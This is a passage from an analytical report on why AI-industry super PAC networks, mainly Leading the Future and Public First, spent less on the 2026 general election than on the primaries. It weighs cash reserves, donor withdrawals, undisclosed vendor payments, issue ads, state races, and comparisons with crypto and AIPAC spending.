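The nonprofit probably had not run out of money. Leaving out Anthropic's gifts, it had raised more than $60 million. The super PACs had spent $23.3 million by October 22, some of it from their own donors. That left at least $37 million for everything else, including staff, issue ads and state races such as Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Brad Carson's plan included about 39 more races. Spending $600,000 on each, as much as the network spent in Colorado, would have cost about $23 million.

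Public First could probably have paid for a large fall campaign, but other donors may have set their own restrictions. Tax rules also bar a 501(c)(4) group from making elections its main activity, which many groups take to mean keeping political spending below half of the total. Public First Action had already put perhaps $20 million into its super PACs, so it may have needed to spend more on education before it could send them much more.

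Still, it had some election money that fall, since it gave $3 million to support Scott Wiener in California.

### Leading the Future had cash to spare

Leading the Future's super PACs entered 2026 with $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz then gave another $25 million. The network reported $34 million in its last filing before Bot Mutiny's October 29 article, probably the one covering activity through October 14. Stan, citing WIRED, reported that the network finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

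| Date | Cash | Committees covered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $49.6M | All the network's super PACs |
| End of March | About $51M | Lead committee only |
| End of June | $31.5M | Lead committee only |
| Mid-October (probable date) | $34M | Whole network |
| After the election | Just over $20M | Described as the network's |

Most of the drop between March and June is $20 million that the lead committee moved to Think Big and American Mission, so the network could still spend that money.

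The fall from $34 million to about $20 million is harder to explain. The network spent about $10 million on the general election, some of it before mid-October, so general-election ads account for only part of the $14 million decline. Overhead, bills for earlier work and payments to state committees or the nonprofit could make up the rest. The final figure might also cover only the lead committee, in which case the network had more left.

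Leading the Future therefore had money that it chose not to spend. If it had put the remaining $20 million into the general election, it would have spent about $30 million there, slightly more than the estimated $27.6 million it spent on primaries. That $20 million could have paid for more than 30 campaigns the size of Public First's in Colorado.

A shortage of cash can't explain Leading the Future's smaller general election campaign. A political committee needs to keep some money for salaries and final bills, but surely not $20 million. President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million and had almost nothing left after the election, according to a New York Times report quoted by Political Wire.

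### Why the announced totals were so much higher

The cash balances look small compared with the sums the network announced, which were $125 million for the second half of 2025 and more than $140 million in total by April. FEC filings showed $75.8 million by early July, made up of $50.8 million from 2025 and the $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave in February.

Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. Its data center committee, Building the Future, also reported none, but it must have received money after September 30 because it later spent $2.51 million. Even if all of that came from new donors, the network's FEC receipts would still be slightly under $80 million.

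Nonprofit money explains part of the gap. NOTUS reported that the $125 million included nonprofit money and that the network claimed $70 million in cash at the start of 2026. Its super PACs held $49.6 million of that cash, so about $20 million was probably in Build American AI or other groups that don't report to the FEC.

Much of the rest of the $125 million had probably been promised but not yet received. If the network had received all of it and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million in about five months. Its super PACs had spent only about $1 million. Build American AI had announced an ad campaign of at least $10 million, but it is unlikely to have spent more than $50 million by New Year.

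Two expected gifts of $25 million each would account for most of the missing $55 million. One is the February donation from Andreessen and Horowitz, and the other is a second donation from Greg and Anna Brockman, which never came. This is a reconstruction, since the network hasn't published a breakdown, but it comes within about $4 million of the announced total, and the nonprofits could easily have spent the difference.

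The April figure fits the same pattern. It was about $64 million higher than the FEC receipts. The Brockmans' missing $25 million could explain more than a third of the difference, and nonprofit donations, gifts to state committees and other promises could explain the rest.

Bloomberg Government reported in February that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million during the year, but the network never had that much in accounts that could pay for federal campaign ads. Its $10 million in spending on the general election is far below the plan, but part of that apparent retreat is the difference between what the network announced and what it received.

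### Brockman's second gift and Altman's remark

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February, it told The New York Times that the second payment would arrive by the end of March. The payment had not come by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Brockman explained the decision to OpenAI employees in a June Slack message that the Times obtained and reported on September 30. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here." He said the couple "have no plans to donate more at this time."

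That wording leaves room for a later donation, and it doesn't mention voters, polls or the network's candidates. Brockman gave trouble inside OpenAI as his reason. Employees had criticized the first donation as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan summarized. Ten days before Brockman's message, OpenAI said publicly that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

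Brockman may also have had doubts about the spending itself. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the super PAC's choices. Guardrails Alliance attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though the group had an interest in claiming a success.

In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more broadly that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan's paraphrase. Charles (2026) presented the remark as an admission of failure in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*.

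Leading the Future had been on the winning side in most of its primaries, so Altman can't have meant simply that the industry's candidates were losing. He may have meant that the money was damaging the industry's reputation or doing little to change policy. Either would support the idea that people close to the network's donors had lost faith in this kind of spending. But Altman doesn't run Leading the Future, and its new data center committee began advertising in South Carolina about ten days after his comment.

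### Whether public hostility worked through donors

The network's loss of a donor may be connected to public hostility toward AI. As AI became less popular, OpenAI employees may have grown less willing to see their president's name attached to a campaign against regulation. In that case, public hostility could have reduced the network's funding even if no candidate lost votes because of it.

The Brockman case supports this only in part. The employees reportedly objected to what the super PAC was trying to do. Staff at an AI company can object to a campaign against regulation without having followed public opinion, and Brockman's message doesn't separate the two influences.

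The timing also fits poorly with the simple explanation that lost donations caused lower spending. The second gift was already late by April, yet Leading the Future went on to spend millions against Bores. If the missing $25 million had forced it to cut spending, the most expensive primary of the year would have been an obvious place to do so.

A donor's departure could still have made the network more cautious with its money. Leading the Future had lost one of its two main sources of money and received no new donations in the third quarter, so it might have held back cash it thought would be hard to replace, even if it had plenty. This explanation seems more plausible than a cash shortage, though nobody at the network has given it.

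The Brockmans are the only major donors known to have dropped a planned gift, so the evidence doesn't support claims that donors fled in large numbers. The item republished by Cedar News said the network was "hemorrhaging donors," and Public First's spokesman made a similar claim. The Andreessen Horowitz founders had given nothing new for months, but they had already provided $50 million and may have seen no need to give more while so much was unspent.

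Public First, by contrast, raised $20 million in ten days in late June. The group attributed the money to a backlash against spending by pro-AI super PACs, though it had a fundraising incentive to say so. Bores's defeat fell within those ten days, which is consistent with that explanation. If the group was right, hostility to the industry helped Public First raise money while discouraging donations to Leading the Future. But Public First cut its election spending more steeply, so a loss of donors can't explain both networks' cuts.

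### What the unspent money could be for

Super PACs don't have to spend their money by election day. Leading the Future could keep its $20 million for the 2028 primaries, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, with about $4 million left over. The unspent money could also help it lobby the new Congress by putting pressure on members before they vote on preemption.

The network is less likely to have saved the money to pay lobbyists directly. Donors who want to fund lobbying or issue ads can give anonymously to Build American AI, so they have little reason to leave money for this in a super PAC. Donors could also have waited until 2028 to give, so saving for that election makes most sense if the network doubted they would give again.

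Public First Action already plans to spend money on the new Congress. Anthropic gave the group $40 million for education and policy work, so whatever remains can pay for lobbying on AI bills in 2027 but not for the next round of primaries.

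## The view that spending moved to channels the count misses

Spending may have fallen less after the primaries than Sledge's count shows if the networks moved money into activities that Sledge did not count. Sledge suggested that the fight over Alex Bores had forced the industry "to step away from the limelight," and Public First's spokesman said Leading the Future was "going dark."

The spokesman may have meant that Leading the Future was hiding its spending, but his next sentence, as Bot Mutiny quoted it, was about backers walking away, which sounds more like a group winding down. It would also be awkward for Public First to complain about hidden donors, because most of the money in its network's three super PACs had come from its nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. The nonprofit had given them $24.3 million, according to figures Koltai took from FEC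 filings.

Critics object to several practices that affect the count in different ways. Leading the Future's super PACs report what they spend on each candidate, but they pay through two companies that conceal who did the work. Both networks also spend money that never appears as an independent expenditure, mainly on issue ads and state elections. AI groups outside the two networks report spending that Sledge left out.

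The payments through the two companies can't change the size of the drop, because Sledge's totals already include the ads those payments bought. The other spending could change it, but only if that spending grew after the primaries. A nonprofit that ran issue ads at the same rate all year, for example, wouldn't have changed the drop.

### The Delaware companies

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, has paid Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million since December 2025, Bot Mutiny reported. Think Big, the Democratic arm, has paid Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million. The payments total $38.7 million, compared with about $35 million in independent expenditures by the two super PACs. Polling, research and consulting probably account for most of the difference.

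In May, the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate. According to its *Complaint* (2026), Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and have no websites. Lantern's only known client is Think Big, and Summit Ridge's only known clients are American Mission and a Florida committee that Leading the Future funds. Yet the super PACs reported paying the two companies for a wide range of expenses, including television ads, text messages, polling, and bank fees.

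Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but not always the subcontractors those payees hire. In 1983, the FEC told Walter Mondale's campaign that it could list only its media firm because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail all three tests and merely pass payments on to other firms.

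The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Two independent consulting firms would be unlikely to register on the same day and then each work for one half of the same political network. But the complaint doesn't identify any of the firms it says the super PACs are hiding. The law is also less settled than the facts. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC. They argued that a committee has to report a subcontractor only if the company it paid was merely a conduit for the subcontractor. The Campaign Legal Center says that reading is wrong and is fighting the dismissal in court.

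The complaint is less reliable on the network's income. It says wealthy tech investors gave more than $125 million, but that figure counts Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and again under its founders' names. Leading the Future's first-quarter report lists the founders' shares as attributions of the firm's donation, not as additional money. Without the double counting, the total is about $75 million. The mistake doesn't affect the allegation about the two companies.

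Leading the Future told WIRED that its practice is legal, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's article. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept that the vendors might not want the public to know they worked for the super PACs. That could reflect the industry's poor reputation, particularly among consultants who depend on Democratic clients. But the network set up this arrangement before the first primaries, so it was not a response to the backlash in the fall.

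The FEC hasn't been able to act on the complaint because it has only two commissioners and needs four for a quorum. Garrett (2025) explains in a report for Congress that without a quorum, the FEC can't hold hearings, issue rules or enforce campaign finance law. The law stays in force, and the FEC can enforce it once it has a quorum again.

As of December 7, 2026, the FEC still lacked a quorum but could soon regain one. The Senate Rules Committee had approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7 and would probably confirm them (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

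Even with four members, the FEC may take a long time to decide the case. It has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of which are close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. The AI complaint is less urgent because the payments began in December 2025. Opening an investigation also requires four votes, so a four-member commission would have to be unanimous.

The FEC's lack of a quorum probably had little effect on the spending totals. Its staff kept publishing reports throughout the election. The commission lost its quorum before either network existed, so if weak enforcement encouraged secrecy, it did so in the primaries as much as in the fall.

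### Issue ads

Counts of independent expenditures exclude issue ads because these ads don't tell anyone how to vote. The FEC does require a separate report when a group spends more than $10,000 on television or radio ads that name a federal candidate and air in the 60 days before a general election. That rule doesn't cover online ads or mail.

Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, was already advertising during the primaries. It was running the $10 million campaign it had announced in 2025. By May 2026 it was also paying lifestyle influencers to promote the US AI industry, according to a WIRED report cited in the complaint.

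On August 31, it announced another campaign, to build support for data centers. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group planned to spend "millions" but gave no exact amount. The campaign was to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and would pay for ads, research and local organizing. The group said it was focusing on issues, not specific races, but ads defending data centers could help candidates who supported them, and Kansas and Ohio both had competitive Senate races.

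This is the best evidence that Leading the Future's side did more issue advertising after the primaries. But the group planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027, so some of the money may not have been meant for the fall election.

Curi reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash at the time. That was more than Leading the Future's super PACs reported in October. At the start of 2026, the network seemed to have only about $20 million outside its super PACs. If all of that belonged to Build American AI, the nonprofit must have received at least $30 million more by the end of August.

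If donors gave that money over the summer, they switched from the super PACs to a group that doesn't have to name them. But they may have given it earlier. By April, the network claimed to have raised about $64 million more than its FEC filings showed, and donations to Build American AI could account for most of the difference. In that case, unpaid pledges made up less of the announced total than the super PACs' filings alone suggest, and donors chose the nonprofit well before the general election.

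Public First Action may have spent even more outside the count. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that in July the group announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered friendly to AI safeguards. The network's super PACs spent only about $3.6 million between early July and October 26, so they can't have spent most of the $15 million by then. Either the nonprofit spent it on issue ads or other activities, or the network didn't carry out the plan in full.

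The nonprofit's $3 million gift to help Scott Wiener is easier to confirm. It went to another super PAC, so it doesn't appear among the Public First super PACs' independent expenditures, but it was clearly for the general election. If it is included, the network spent $4.1 million in that period rather than $1.1 million, a drop of 82% rather than 95%.

If Public First Action also spent the whole $15 million it announced before the election, and none of it went through the super PACs, the network's total would reach $19.1 million, only 18% less than the $23.3 million it spent on primaries. This is the most favorable case for the claim, since it also assumes that Public First Action had no uncounted spending during the primaries.

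### State elections

Candidates and committees in state races report to state authorities, so their spending is often public but doesn't appear in Sledge's count of congressional races. Leading the Future's largest known commitment in a state race was $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, run for governor of Florida.

Leading the Future gave $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida, on March 4, according to Jax Today (2026). The gift matches $3 million in "other disbursements" in the network's first-quarter FEC report. The committee listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address and spent $2 million on ads for Donalds within about a month of registering, WGCU (2026) reported.

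Public First also advertised for Donalds. Jenkins reported that its ads cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, while Leading the Future's ads left out AI and promoted his endorsement by President Trump. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) reported that Public First had spent "millions" on the race by mid-August. Both networks seem to have been competing for influence over a candidate they expected to win.

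| Spender | Beneficiary | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Byron Donalds, Florida governor | $5M pledged, $3M given by March | Primary season |
| Leading the Future | Ty Masterson, Kansas governor | $800,000 | Before the August primary |
| Leading the Future | 18 Republican legislative candidates in eight states | No amount disclosed | Endorsed by August |
| Public First | Byron Donalds | "Millions" | By mid-August |
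| Meta's super PACs | State candidates in several states | $65M planned | Whole cycle |
| California Leads (Meta and Google) | California legislative candidates | $10M fund | Formed by January |

Most of the networks' known state spending came before the primaries ended. Including it in the count would raise their spring and summer totals and could make the later drop look larger.

Leading the Future could still have funded some state spending in the fall. Its lead committee had disbursed about $44 million by the end of June, based on its receipts and remaining cash. Koltai put the total at about $52 million in early November, using the latest filings. Think Big and American Mission had received all of their $40 million by June, so the additional $8 million or so went elsewhere.

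The remaining $2 million of the Donalds pledge and the $800,000 for Masterson could account for part of that. Overhead would account for some of the rest, and the lead committee may also have paid for Building the Future's ads, which the FEC count already includes. Even if the whole $8 million had gone to state general elections, Leading the Future's general election total would have been $18 million, well below the $27.6 million it spent on congressional primaries.

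Meta's super PACs planned to spend much more, $65 million. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a Tech Oversight Project count that Jenkins cited. If Meta's super PACs spent close to what they planned, they must have spent most of it after August, and state-level AI spending probably rose sharply in the fall. That spending is a reason to doubt that the whole industry withdrew from politics, but Meta isn't part of either network, so it can't explain what Leading the Future and Public First did.

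### AI groups outside the two networks

Other AI groups did spend on contested congressional races in the fall. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent about $2.1 million supporting four Republican Senate candidates, according to White's figures. Its Kansas ad suggests it wants lighter rules, though one ad is weak evidence. White's list of election results doesn't name the group's donors.

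Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group. Jenkins reported that its backers include tech employees, union members and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which provided most of Leading the Future's money. The group spent $285,000 supporting Bores in his primary and later spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout.

Counting these groups makes the industry-wide fall smaller but does not remove it. AI committees outside the two networks spent roughly $17 million over the cycle, of which at least $5 million went to primaries, mostly to help Bores. Even if the other $12 million all went to the general election, AI groups would have spent about $56 million on primaries and $23 million on the general election, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

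Even on that generous assumption, spending fell sharply. There is also no sign that money moved from the two networks to these groups. Guardrails Alliance had its own donors from the start and was not a hidden outlet for Leading the Future.

### How much spending would have had to move

The claim fits Public First better than Leading the Future, although Public First's spokesman made the accusation. The gift for Wiener and the $15 million announced in July could together explain most of Public First's apparent cut in spending.

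Leading the Future spent about $17.6 million less on the general election than on the primaries, even using the later figure of $10 million for the general election. Build American AI had enough cash to make up the difference, but it would have had to spend that much more on election-related issue ads in the fall than during the primaries. If it spent $10 million on them during the primaries, it would have needed to spend $27.6 million in the fall, more than half of its cash, and it had only nine weeks between announcing the data center campaign and election day.

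A television campaign of that size would be hard to hide. Stations have to publish records of political ad purchases, and reporters in Florida used them to find a purchase of about $63,000 at one Tampa station. Online ads and payments to influencers leave fewer public records, so Build American AI could have spent several million dollars on them without anyone producing a reliable total, but it is much less likely to have spent $27.6 million that way.

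## Evidence that separates the four explanations

Any of the four explanations could account for a fall in spending, so the fall alone can't show which is right. But they imply different things about similar groups, timing, and which network should have cut back more.

| Explanation | Other single-issue groups | Timing | The two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hostility | Unpopular groups avoid contested general elections, obscure ones don't | Spending falls after hostility rises | Leading the Future cuts more |
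| Primaries give more influence | Most groups cut back after the primaries | Spending follows the primary calendar, whatever the polls show | Both cut by a similar share |
| Donors and budgets | Groups with money left keep spending | Spending falls after donations stop | The network with less money cuts more |
| Uncounted channels | Unpopular groups hide their spending | Uncounted spending rises as counted spending falls | The network with more of its money in a nonprofit appears to cut more |

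These predictions come from the simplest version of each explanation. A failed prediction doesn't rule out every version, because hostility, for example, could also work slowly or through donors.

### Crypto kept spending in the fall

Crypto super PACs faced the same election calendar but spent more on the general election than on primaries, about $94 million compared with $77 million. By White's figures, about $83 million of the general election money went to competitive races or underdogs. That is 49% of their total spending in the cycle, compared with 5% for the AI networks in Sledge's count.

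Two Senate races account for most of it. In Ohio, crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican Jon Husted and another $24 million opposing Sherrod Brown (Grigera Naón, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, 2026), but Brown won. In Nebraska, Fairshake spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn, who lost to Senator Pete Ricketts.

Outside those two races, crypto's general election spending was about $16 million, or 17% of the remaining total. The AI networks' share was 14% by October 26. Leaving out the two biggest fall races was bound to lower crypto's share, but the result shows how few candidates the industry backed heavily in November. White found 26 seats that each drew about $150,000.

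The pattern was similar in 2024, when crypto groups spent about $60 million, or 45% of their $132.9 million total, on the Senate races in Ohio, Michigan and Arizona. In two of those races, the money helped Democrats. In 2026, crypto groups spent no more than about $1 million helping any one Democrat in a general election, and the largest sums went to incumbents in safe or likely seats. Even the crypto industry, which invented the two-party model, had stopped using it in contested general elections.

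Crypto groups had far more money, about $260 million compared with roughly $76 million in Leading the Future's FEC receipts. But a smaller budget doesn't explain why Leading the Future put a smaller share of its money into contested general elections. Crypto groups put in about 32% of their funds. The same share of Leading the Future's receipts would have been about $24 million, several times what it spent on Darline Graham, the only candidate it backed in a race rated competitive.

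By early June, the two networks had spent similar shares of the money they had raised. According to Citation Needed, Fairshake had spent $58.1 million of its $204.3 million on candidates, or 28%, and Leading the Future had spent $18.1 million of its $75.8 million, or 24%. Over the rest of the cycle, Fairshake spent about two-thirds of its remaining money, and Leading the Future spent about one-third. The difference therefore arose mostly after early June, and Ohio accounts for much of it.

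Crypto's lower profile is a more serious problem for the comparison. Its ads typically don't mention cryptocurrency, and Brown said much less about the industry in 2026 than before, according to The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election* (2026). A candidate who avoids the subject gives voters little reason to vote against the candidates the industry supports. If hostility kept AI groups out of contested races, we would still expect crypto groups to enter them.

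### AIPAC stayed in a contested race under attack

AIPAC is a better test of the hostility explanation because its money was at least as controversial as AI money. Al-Monitor's *US midterms put pro-Israel powerhouse AIPAC on defensive* (2026) described AIPAC's support as a liability in many races.

AIPAC has concentrated on primaries. In 2024, the biggest targets of its super PAC, United Democracy Project, were Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, Democratic incumbents who lost primaries in safe seats. *AIPAC, One of the Biggest Spenders on U.S. Elections* (Medina, Zdun and González Gómez, 2026) reports that AIPAC's affiliated committees had spent $67.2 million on the 2026 elections by August 4, much of it in Democratic primaries. They spent $29.3 million in the whole 2021–2022 cycle, according to *AIPAC’s Network Has Already Spent $67.2 Million to Shape the Midterm Elections* (Seidman, 2026), so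 hostility toward AIPAC had not reduced its overall spending.

More than $30 million of the 2026 money supported Haley Stevens against Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. El-Sayed won, and an AIPAC-affiliated super PAC then spent more than $12 million against him in the last weeks of the general election. When that is added to the $67.2 million, the general election accounts for about 15% of the total. This estimate is rough because it leaves out later primaries and any other general election races.

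AIPAC cut its spending against El-Sayed by about 60% between the primary and the general election, to $12 million. That is close to Leading the Future's overall fall of 64%. But $12 million is still a large sum for a contested race, especially against a candidate who had made AIPAC's money an issue and mockingly thanked the group in his victory speech. Leading the Future also had a reason to oppose El-Sayed, but it was still staying out of the race in late October.

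AIPAC responded to its bad reputation by making its spending harder to trace. In March, three new super PACs in Illinois formed so late that they could legally wait until after the primaries to name their donors. Their filings showed that United Democracy Project had funded two of them, and that one of those two had given $1 million to the third. *The Pro-Israel Super PAC Cinematic Universe* (Dayen, 2026) counted nine committees that had received money from United Democracy Project and an allied group, Democratic Majority for Israel.

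Bumgarner (2026) wrote in *AIPAC Went Undercover in 2026. These Democrats Kept Cashing the Checks* that United Democracy Project sent $13.1 million through other committees. The figure comes from a newsletter writer, but FEC filings support the Illinois part of the account. One of the new committees, Affordable Chicago Now, spent nearly $4.4 million supporting Donna Miller in Illinois's 2nd district. That was more than four times what Public First spent against Jesse Jackson Jr. in the same race, so Public First's claim to have influenced the result looks even weaker.

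Lacy (2026), in *AIPAC Isn’t Retreating. Here’s How It’s Already Shaping the Next Congress*, found that AIPAC or its super PAC had spent money on 333 of the 473 seats up for election. In October, AIPAC announced it would stop endorsing candidates and giving to them directly, though Lacy expected its super PAC to keep spending heavily. Sledge's claim that AIPAC moved its spending "underground" is therefore right about who appeared to be paying. But money sent through another super PAC still appears in FEC records as that committee's spending, and its source usually becomes public after the vote, so it is easier to trace than a nonprofit's spending on issue ads.

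Building the Future also started late enough that its donors could have remained secret until after the election. But its connection to Leading the Future was public, and its name did little to hide its support for data centers.

Spending less after the primaries seems fairly normal for a group with one issue and interests in both parties. By July 21, AI, crypto and AIPAC super PACs had spent a combined total of more than $180 million and had often been on the same side in Democratic primaries, according to The Nation (2026). In the fall, the crypto and AIPAC groups each made large exceptions to the lower spending for opponents they particularly wanted to beat, while Leading the Future made its largest exception to help an ally.

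### Whether spending fell before or after hostility rose

Leading the Future received its largest gifts before AI money became a campaign issue. Citation Needed dates Andreessen and Horowitz's first gift to August 22, 2025, the Brockmans' to September 12, and Andreessen and Horowitz's second to February 11, 2026.

The spending came later. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an online tracker, lists $11.3 million spent by Leading the Future and $3 million by Public First as of March 6. These figures may be slightly high because the tracker includes some state filings. Together with the June and July snapshots, Sledge's count and the later general election total, they give a rough timeline of the spending.

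| Period | Both networks' spending | Bores's race | Other races, monthly rate | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To March 6 | $14.3M | About $2M | About $5.5M | Andreessen and Horowitz's second gift |
| March 7 to early June | $14.7M | About $8M | About $2M | March polls show hostility to AI; Brockmans' second gift misses its deadline |
| Early June to early July | $16.5M | About $11M | About $5.5M | Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more; Bores loses |
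| Early July to October 26 | $13.7M | None | $3.9M | July poll shows growing opposition to data centers; Altman says AI money isn't working |
| October 27 to November 3 | At least $2.6M | None | About $10M | October 28 poll shows Graham tied |

The first monthly rate covers January 1 to March 6 because the networks had spent very little in 2025. The last monthly rate is based on only eight days of spending, so it shows a burst rather than a sustained campaign.

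About three-quarters of the money in Sledge's count was spent after March 6, and polls in March already showed that Americans disliked AI. The most expensive period began in June, a month after a poll suggested that voters preferred candidates backed by supporters of strict AI rules. If general hostility to AI was enough to make the networks hold back, they should have held back before spending another $11 million on Bores's race.

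The networks may have reacted to the New York race rather than to national polls. Bores made their money a campaign issue there and nearly won, which could have taught them to avoid similar fights. Leading the Future didn't stop spending, since it bought ads for Kevin Hern's general election campaign in Oklahoma nine days after Bores lost. But that was a safe seat, so the purchase is consistent with the network becoming more careful about where it spent.

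The primary calendar makes it hard to test whether growing hostility to AI reduced the spending. Spending on other races was high before the March primaries, low in the spring and high again in June. Primary spending also had to end when the primaries did, whatever voters thought of AI. Hostility might explain why the networks didn't replace more of it with general election spending, but hostility was growing during the same months when any group would have made that switch, so the timing alone can't show whether it was the reason.

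Altman's remark came too late to explain that choice. He spoke about a month before the election, and Leading the Future had avoided most contested races all summer. Its spending then sped up, with about $2.6 million spent in the last eight days, at least $1.8 million of it on Graham if the tracker's latest total is right. Fear of a backlash should have been strongest then, after months of attacks on "Data Center Darline."

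Donations don't explain the timing of spending any better for Leading the Future. Its spending peaked in June, four months after the last large donation in its FEC record.

Public First's spending followed its income much more closely. Citation Needed shows that four Anthropic employees gave Public First's lead super PAC about $2.15 million from June 8 to June 11. By June 22, the day before the New York primary, the network's Democratic arm had spent $10.8 million supporting Bores, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, another online tracker. It had spent at most $4.3 million of that before early June.

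The last gift from an Anthropic employee on Citation Needed's list is dated June 22. The list is an incomplete record of Public First's income, so there may have been later gifts. Still, the dates suggest that some donors cared about electing Bores in particular and might not have given money to support other candidates in the fall.

### What the difference between the networks shows

Public First cut its spending by an estimated 95%, compared with 73% for Leading the Future. Public First's cut is still larger if its gift to support Scott Wiener is counted. If fear of voters had caused the cuts, Leading the Future should have cut more.

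Public First also faced hostility. In North Carolina's March primary, it spent $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, who supported a moratorium on data centers. Foushee won by one percentage point. Allam told The Intercept that AIPAC and the Anthropic-backed groups had helped decide the race.

A limited election budget fits Public First better, though the limit was probably how much its nonprofit could or would spend on elections rather than a lack of money.

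Which network made the larger cut depends partly on spending that neither has disclosed, which is a serious weakness in this comparison. If Public First Action spent the whole $15 million it announced in July on the fall campaign, Leading the Future would have made the larger cut, as the hostility view predicts. But Leading the Future's own nonprofit may also have spent more on issue ads, which would make its cut smaller.

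Leading the Future's choice to finish with more than $20 million unspent is firmer evidence of retreat, though not conclusive. By Grigera Naón's figures, crypto groups finished with about $90 million unspent, roughly a third of what they had raised, compared with about a quarter for Leading the Future. The crypto groups kept that much even after spending heavily in Ohio, so a large reserve seems to be part of the model the AI networks copied.

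### Explanations that can hold together

The advantages of primaries and the fear of a backlash could both have influenced Leading the Future. The network might have planned to spend most of its money in primaries and then avoided contested general elections because AI had become unpopular. Either explanation would lead to little spending in the fall, so most of the network's behavior is consistent with both. Worries about future donations could also have made it more cautious.

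Public First could have cut its spending because its election budget was limited, its donors were mainly interested in Bores, and some of its spending went through its nonprofit. The super PACs could also have spent less in public because of hostility, as AIPAC did. The uncounted-channels explanation conflicts with the others only if it claims that total spending never fell, since the others assume it did.

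Neither of the main explanations for Leading the Future's spending fits South Carolina well, because the Senate race there was expensive and contested, and Graham's opponent was campaigning against data centers and AI money. Yet the network spent $5.2 million for Graham, including the runoff, according to Citation Needed's latest total. It spent more only against Bores.

The closest parallel is Fairshake's spending in Nebraska. Ricketts, like Graham, was a Republican senator in a normally safe state who faced an unexpectedly strong challenge. Ricketts was useful to the crypto industry on the Senate Banking Committee, and Graham had publicly supported building data centers. Fairshake and Leading the Future each committed between 5% and 7% of the money they had raised. Leading the Future may have decided that abandoning an ally under attack for supporting data centers would discourage other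 politicians from supporting them. It did not give Laurie Buckhout similar help in North Carolina, but she was challenging an incumbent in a district that had looked competitive from the start.
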